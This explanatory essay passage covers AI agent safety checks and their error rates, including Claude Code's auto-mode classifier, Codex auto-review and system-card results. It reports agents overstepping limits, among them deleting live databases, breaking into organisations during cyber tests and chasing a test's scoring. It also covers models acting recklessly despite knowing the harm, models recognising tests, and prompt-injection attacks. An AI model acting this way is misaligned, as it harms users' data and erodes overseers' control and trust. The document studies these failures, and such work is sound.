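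One critic of the essay argued that a useful assistant needs a great deal of information about what people want, and that a system with this information knows a lot about people. Each bit of it halves the range of things a system might do, so 20 bits would narrow a million possibilities to about one. By this reasoning, a system can do without human models only if its task is simple to specify or people specify it in great detail.

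Garrabrant discussed the other side of the argument in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. They compared science-only systems mainly with Christiano's iterated amplification, in which people help to oversee how an AI reasons as well as what it produces. Shah argued that how much an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task. An AI for physics needs to know little about them, while one for marketing needs to know a lot. But he came to accept that feedback on an AI's reasoning also teaches it about people. As a rough illustration, he suggested that such feedback might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system but by only 1% in a marketing system.

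Developers who want to keep human information out of a physics system may therefore have to give up feedback on its reasoning. If they reward only correct results, the system could reach those results in ways that nobody understands or approves of. Suppose it designs a power station on the false assumption that nobody lives on the surrounding land. An overseer who followed its reasoning could point out the mistake, but one who saw only the finished calculations might not notice it.

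Garrabrant thought avoiding human models might still be the better choice. He was very pessimistic about telling a helpful AI from a manipulative one when both were thinking about people, but he thought that with 20 years of serious effort, researchers might at least be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He agreed that a science-only AI might be safer while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but thought a far more capable one could have reasons to seek resources, learn about people quickly and then act against them. He loosely guessed that the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant claimed only that avoiding human models carried a different kind of risk and deserved more attention, not that it would probably work.

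### Where the option is still open

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted developers to decide early whether a system would model people, and then to model them either very well or not at all. It is too late to make that decision for today's leading general-purpose systems, because they learned from vast amounts of human writing. Restricting such a system to scientific questions would not remove what it has already learned about people.

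Developers can still avoid modelling people in specialised systems, such as KataGo, whose training data come from simulations, measurements or formal rules, as long as they can score the results without asking for anyone's opinion. In the 2021 discussion, Shah gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of scientific work that needs no human model. A program that solves equations could also qualify. A transport-planning system would qualify only in part, because developers can measure travel times and reliability, but predicting how many passengers will use a new line means predicting human behaviour.

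General agents that model humans can still use safety checks that contain no human model. A commenter on the essay argued for combining different kinds of safeguard because they are less likely to fail together. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with a 60% chance of preventing a given accident. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they always fail together, it is 60%. A check on whether an action is reversible will probably fail in different cases from a model trained on people's opinions, so it can be worth having even if it is less accurate.

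The designer's choice is therefore partly about how much knowledge of people each component should have.

| What the component has | Dangers it is better at recognising | Dangers it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world, but no human model | Lost data, physical damage and toxic chemicals | Few from knowing about people, but it misses harms that depend on their opinions or reactions |
| A predictor of people's verdicts | Actions that people would object to, such as theft | An agent trained to satisfy it may learn to exploit its mistakes |
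| A detailed model of how particular people think | Misleading messages and decisions they would regret | Manipulation, more harmful bugs and possibly suffering in simulations |
| A human-like mind | Possibly dangers that people sense but cannot explain | Mistreatment of a mind that may deserve moral consideration |

Keeping a verdict predictor separate from the agent's planner can preserve much of the predictor's benefit while limiting the danger. The planner should not be able to consult the predictor when wording a request for approval. Developers also should not reward the planner for avoiding the predictor's warnings, since that could teach it to find dangerous actions that the predictor doesn't flag. But a planner that never learns from the warnings will keep proposing actions that trigger them, so the principal will face more interruptions.

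## Testing whether a system recognises high-impact actions

A danger predictor, a reversibility check, a fixed rule or a habit of asking is worth the interruptions only if it catches most of the high-impact actions an agent proposes. Developers can test any of these by having people label a set of actions and counting how often the system disagrees with the labels.

### Building the test

Developers must first define which actions count as high-impact. Zhu's condition refers to the principal's opinion, so the definition should come from the people the system will work for. A scale helps them be consistent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one that runs from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A separate scale measures how explicitly the user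 asked for the action.

Impact and authorisation need separate scales because an action can be both high-impact and authorised. If an owner tells an agent to delete an old database, the system should recognise the deletion as high-impact, but a permission check should probably allow it. Most published tests measure whether an agent stayed within its authority. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the user did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads sensitive data. Creating an unauthorised empty file would meet this definition, though few people would call it high-impact.

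At least two people who know the work should then label each action without seeing the system's verdict. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading. If each of them calls 98% of actions harmless, they will agree about 96% of the time even if they label at random. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

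which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Qu and colleagues used automatic rules to label agents' behaviour and had a person relabel 50 runs, which gave a kappa of 0.73. The rules caught every run that the person considered overeager, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were ones that the person considered acceptable.

Another way to label a run is to check its results. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, listed what an agent should change in each task and what it had to leave alone, then compared the system's state before and after the run. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) checks both whether the agent caused harm and whether it finished its task, so it can count the runs in which the agent did both. Such checks are repeatable, but someone still has to decide which changes are harmful.

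The test also needs cases unlike the training data. A random tenth of the examples will not provide them, because the remaining examples will include similar ones. A developer should instead hold back whole kinds of action. For example, a system trained on deleted files and databases could be tested on cancelled insurance policies and changed access rights. The test should also include harmless actions that look dangerous, such as wiping an empty test volume, and dangerous ones that look routine.

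Ji and colleagues varied such cases systematically. They wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 tasks, changing how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely the user identified its target, and how far a mistake would spread. The files and tools stayed the same, so any change in an agent's behaviour came from the wording.

### How many cases are enough

High-impact actions are rare, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them are high-impact, a system that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time but misses all 20.

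Suppose a system has a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The chance that it misses at least one of the 20 high-impact actions is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. It also asks roughly 100 needless questions, since 1% of the 9,980 harmless actions is 99.8. Only about one in six of its questions concerns a high-impact action.

Showing that a miss rate is this low takes many test cases. If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that a system misses none of *n* high-impact cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if a system misses none of *n* cases, its developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

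| High-impact cases tested, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4,700 cases to show a rate below 0.1%. If one action in 500 is high-impact, as in the example, finding 3,000 of them in ordinary use means reviewing 1.5 million actions. Developers therefore invent most of their dangerous cases, and the limit applies only to cases like the invented ones.

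The cases also have to be independent, which variations on one scenario are not. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests safety checks on 160 inputs, made by placing each of 40 scenarios in four contexts that differ in what the user has authorised. If a check got all 160 right, the formula would give a limit of about 2%. But if the check always succeeded or failed on all four versions of a scenario together, there would be only 40 independent cases, and the limit would be 7.5%.

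This affects a result Anthropic published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried 72 attacks ten times each on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The attacks hid instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three models tested with Claude Code's automatic permission check. The upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if there were only 72 independent attempts.

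### Error rates of automatic permission checks

Claude Code's auto mode decides whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. A quick filter checks each action, and the model reasons at length only about actions the filter flags.

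| Test | Quick filter alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For the agent with 20 high-impact actions in 10,000, the quick filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms and miss one or two dangerous actions. The full check would raise about 40 false alarms and miss three or four dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted more misses because frequent false alarms would make auto mode impractical. A false alarm usually doesn't affect the user, because the agent first looks for a safer way to continue.

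The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so they could not include a dangerous action that nobody noticed.

OpenAI has a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check missed 9.7% of invented overeager actions. It reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. In a sample of 10,000 internal actions, 720 went to review and the check refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In a separate test, the check approved 99.1% of real requests, so its false-alarm rate on those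 requests was probably below 1%. These figures do not show which company's check is better, because each company used its own cases.

An independent test of auto mode found a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target, reach or risk of the action vague. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones.

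Part of the explanation is that auto mode does not check edits to files inside the user's project, and agents often used such edits to get the same effect as a command. These edits made up more than a third of the actions. But among the 160 actions it did examine, the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and raised false alarms on 32% of the others. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose much more ambiguous cases. A miss rate measured on one kind of case may therefore be of little use to a developer dealing with another.

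Whether such rates are acceptable depends partly on how well people would do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests refused only about 5%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose data was at risk. But the result supports the worry that people who face many needless questions stop reading them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

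Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Destructive actions in system cards

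Developers also test how often a model attempts something destructive, and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model has to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to ask, on a live system simulated by another model. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and gave up without properly looking for a safe solution another 0.5% of the time. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, puts the total for both kinds of failure at 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 also reports large reductions in both reckless actions and needless refusals.

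Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in real use inside the company, the model tried to get around restrictions, or to use a service without permission, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The miss rate could be much higher, because most responses offer no opportunity to do anything dangerous. For example, 0.01% of a million responses is 100 attempts, and if only 1,000 of those responses offered an opportunity, the model would have taken one in ten.

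How often a model takes overeager actions also depends on the software around it. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four coding agents on the same set of harmless requests. The share of runs with overeager actions ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues, to 27.7% in Claude Code with the permission check turned off. The model had the same knowledge of people in all four, so the difference must have come from what the software encouraged or allowed it to do.

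### What went wrong in real cases

When an agent does something destructive, it may have failed to see the danger, misread the facts, or seen the danger and gone ahead. More human-like categories would help mainly with failures to see the danger.

**Misread facts.** In the PocketOS deletion, the agent misread the facts, if its own account is right. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two other cases, both from tests, in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command also overwrote the program's source code, and the other removed three database tables. A trial run in an isolated copy revealed these side effects, and a short report of what had changed was enough to get the commands blocked. Understanding the user better would not have revealed either effect.

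In Ji and colleagues' tests with vague instructions, missing facts did far more damage than any other factor. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents affected something they should not have in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several things, the figure rose to 75.1%. Yet the agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would not (65.5%). They either did not notice the higher stakes or did not let them affect the decision. The tests used fairly small models, so larger ones might respond differently.

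Anthropic examined actions that auto mode had wrongly allowed and found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but mistakenly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic's record of incidents includes a similar mistake, in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted a project's branches from a shared server.

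These errors are the best evidence for Zhu from deployed systems because they are about people. A colleague would often know how much a casual request was meant to cover. But the classifier had the concept of a destructive action, and the agent could have asked the user what they meant.

In 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database, losing more than 1,200 records according to Qu and colleagues. The agent may have thought it was connected to a test database, or it may have known the data was live and thought deleting it was reasonable. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the agent had checked and what its user had told it. If the user had clearly told it to leave the data alone, the agent would have known the user's wishes but could still have mistaken the live database for a test one.

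Early versions of Mythos Preview also went beyond their instructions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that one shut down other jobs as well when asked to end a single job, and that one posted internal code publicly against the user's wishes.

Anthropic describes three more cases in which auto mode stopped the agent in time. In one, the agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website. In another, it tried to stop processes on about 2,000 machines or containers and delete work in progress. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. An AI model recognised the danger each time, so detecting these dangers does not require a human mind. The agent may have overlooked them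 because it was concentrating on finishing its task, or it may have noticed them and continued.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The models may have mistaken real servers for part of the exercise, as a person given the same misleading set-up might have. It would be more worrying if a model suspected a server was real and carried on. The misconfiguration alone does not show which happened.

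That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during another cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. This looks more like agents exceeding their limits to pursue a goal than agents failing to recognise a break-in.

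A system may recognise that an action is dangerous and take it anyway. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and studies of its internal activity indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. That conclusion depends on whether the researchers correctly identified what the activity represents. If they did, teaching the model to recognise such actions would not be enough to prevent them.

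The table gives the likeliest diagnosis for each case whose cause is reasonably clear.

| Case | Likeliest diagnosis | Would more human-like judgement have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's database | Misread the facts and exceeded its authority | A little |
| Commands with hidden effects | Misread the facts | No |
| Deleted branches | Misread what the user meant | Probably |
| Most of auto mode's misses that Anthropic examined | Saw the danger but misjudged consent | Probably |
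| Hugging Face break-in | Pursued a goal past its limits | Probably not |
| Mythos 5's reckless actions | Saw the danger and went ahead | Probably not |

Nobody has measured how often a lack of human-like thinking causes failures like these, and publicised incidents are not a representative sample. A missing human concept is not clearly the best explanation for any of these cases, though misjudged consent comes closest and may be common. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode's classifier by attacking it with invented cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old version would have missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught.

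Incident records may still understate the problem Zhu described. People record a failure when they notice the harm, and a system that lacked a human concept might cause harm that looked like ordinary work. For example, the merged records of a father and son would probably not appear in a list of AI incidents.

### When a test misleads

A test cannot show that a system missed a high-impact action if the people who labelled the test cases missed it too. Suppose 200 actions are high-impact, but the labellers recognise only 180 of them. A system that flags exactly those 180 will appear to miss none, when it actually misses 10%. Adding more cases labelled by the same people would not expose the error.

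The risk of shared blind spots is greater when one AI model grades another. In a separate part of the Mythos Preview card, Claude Opus 4.6 scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic warns that a model may score better than it deserves if it reasons like its grader, although Anthropic did not think this had much effect. A Claude model also produced the labels in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which people then checked. A developer can look for shared blind spots by adding labellers with different expertise and by including past actions that seemed harmless until their consequences became known.

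Automatic checks can miss harm too. Qu and colleagues looked for 24 kinds of overeager behaviour and recorded no instances of nine. They traced this to gaps in their detection method, so those zeros were not evidence of safety. Before relying on a count of zero, a developer should plant some examples of the behaviour and confirm that the test detects them.

The wording of a test can also give away the answer. Qu and colleagues compared prompts that stated what the agent was allowed to do with otherwise identical prompts that didn't. In Claude Code, removing this statement raised the rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents had been following a stated boundary, which is easier than working out where it lies. The researchers hand-picked the 76 scenarios in this comparison. In a larger set that also varied other features,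 the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Outside testers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to tell records of real use from recreations of similar tasks, and it was right 78% of the time. In 12% of runs in one set of tests, it raised the possibility, unprompted, that it was being tested. Anthropic's card notes that models can probably recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised the test. The card advises caution about the testers' finding that the model never sabotaged safety research on its own initiative.

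Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic took records of sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had Mythos Preview choose what to do next. It did less damage than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original session. Developers also need to keep comparing test results with what happens in use. A system card that Anthropic published in September 2026 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic had already discussed the change in its August risk report, and explains that the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.
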